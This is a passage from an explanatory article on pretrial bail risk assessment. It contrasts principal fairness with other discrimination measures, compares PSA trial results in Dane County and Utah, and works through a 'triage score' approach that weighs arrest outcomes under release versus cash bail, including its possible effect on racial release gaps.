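Ben-Michael and colleagues judge a decision by what the defendant would do with a signature bond. Imai and colleagues also consider what the same person would do with cash bail, which gives three groups:

| | Misconduct with a signature bond | Misconduct with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Risky | Yes | Yes |

Their standard, **principal fairness**, requires people in the same group to have the same chance of cash bail whatever their race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's measure of discrimination would treat preventable and risky defendants alike, because both would commit misconduct if released.

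The two standards can give different results. Suppose a judge gives cash bail to 60% of preventable defendants and 20% of risky ones, regardless of race. Among 100 white defendants who would commit misconduct if released, 50 are preventable and 50 are risky, so 40 get cash bail. Among 100 such Black defendants, 20 are preventable and 80 are risky, so 28 get cash bail. The judge satisfies principal fairness, but Arnold and colleagues' measure would show a 12-point gap between the two groups.

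Principal fairness makes sense if cash bail is meant to prevent misconduct, since bail cannot do that for someone who will offend anyway. But nobody can observe how the same person behaves under both decisions, so researchers need stronger assumptions to estimate principal fairness. The three groups leave out anyone whom cash bail would make more likely to offend. The method also assumes that the data include everything that affected both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The researchers lacked some of the information that lawyers gave at hearings, so they tested how much missing facts could change the results.

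In the trial, the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the commissioner's decisions. It seemed to widen an existing difference between men and women by making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men who appeared risky. The racial result comes from the same 1,891 cases as the release gap, which are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### Utah judges were harsher than the tool

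Dane County was one of several sites with similar trials, and Danser and colleagues planned to report combined results later. In *Triage Score*, published in June 2026, Imai and colleagues describe another of these trials, held in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so someone arrested again stayed in the same group. The data set has 9,855 cases, but the analysis uses only each person's first arrest during the study.

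The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published results. "Release" means a decision that does not require money.

| | Dane County, without / with PSA | Utah, without / with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% / 65% | 66% / 64% |
| Judge ordered release | 75% / 74% | 18% / 24% |
| Judge overrode a release recommendation | 15% / 11% | 80% / 72% |
| Judge released against the recommendation | 57% / 48% | 15% / 16% |

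The PSA recommended release for about the same share of defendants in both places, but the judges departed from it in almost opposite directions. When the Dane County commissioner and the PSA disagreed, the commissioner was usually more lenient. Utah judges imposed cash bail despite a PSA recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they weren't shown the PSA and 46.1% when they were.

In Utah, the PSA raised the overall share of defendants whom judges released without money bail by 5.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% range of 4 to 7. About 16% of defendants were arrested again within two years without the PSA, and 17% with it. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, though the trial could not rule out an increase of about 2 points.

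The Utah data also suggest that Danser and colleagues' first explanation may not apply everywhere. Among defendants given cash bail without the PSA, 14% of those the tool would have released were arrested again, compared with 23% of the others. The tool's recommendation partly separated higher-risk from lower-risk people, although this comparison does not correct for time in jail.

The main text of *Triage Score* reports no results by race, even though 55% of the defendants were non-white. The overall 5.3-point increase in releases is consistent with increases of 8 points for white defendants and 3 for non-white defendants, which would widen the release gap, or of 3 and 7 points, which would narrow it. Analysing the trial's data by race could show which is closer to the truth, and could give more precise estimates than the Dane County first-year analysis because the trial had about five times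 as many cases.

### Triage scores

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without conditions. The Utah researchers propose a **triage score**, which also considers what the defendant would do under other decisions. They add a fourth group to the three above, for people who would have a new arrest with cash bail but not without it. This could happen if, for example, someone lost a job because of a few days in jail and stole as a result.

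Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the chance to 10% for defendant A but only to 38% for defendant B. A risk score treats them alike. Now suppose a new arrest has a cost of 1 and cash bail has a cost of 0.2. The expected costs are:

| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cash bail | 0.2 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.58 |

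Cash bail is the better choice for A and release is the better choice for B.

The researchers also allow for regret about an unnecessary decision. Suppose a court adds a loss of 0.25 whenever it gives cash bail to someone who would not have been arrested again even without it. Defendant A has a 60% chance of being such a person, so the expected loss from cash bail rises by 0.15, to 0.45. Release is now the better decision for A too.

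This calculation needs only the chance of a new arrest under each decision, because the losses are simply added together. It does not require identifying the individuals whose new arrests could be prevented, which would be impossible. The average rates would not be enough if a loss depended on a particular combination of the two outcomes, such as an extra penalty when cash bail causes a new arrest that would not otherwise have happened.

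Estimating those rates requires comparing similar defendants who got different decisions. This assumes that, among defendants with the same file, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the defendant would behave. The assumption is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County because in Utah the researchers had nearly everything the judges saw, including the police accounts, which they analysed with a language model.

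The results depended heavily on how the researchers weighed the possible harms. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more often they preferred decisions made with the PSA, because these were more lenient. In some scenarios, a rule that considered outcomes under both decisions led to much less cash bail than a rule based on risk alone. The researchers did not build a triage score for courts to use, and say that policymakers would need to decide how to weigh the harms.

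That choice could affect racial gaps. In the Utah data, a person in jail cannot have a new arrest, so cash bail may appear to work best on people who cannot afford it. If defendant A is poor and would stay in jail while B would pay and go home, the rule in the first example would give cash bail only to A. Where Black defendants are less able to pay, such a rule could widen the release gap even if it ignored race and estimated every risk correctly. A court could reduce this problem by treating bail that keeps someone in jail as much worse than bail the person can pay.
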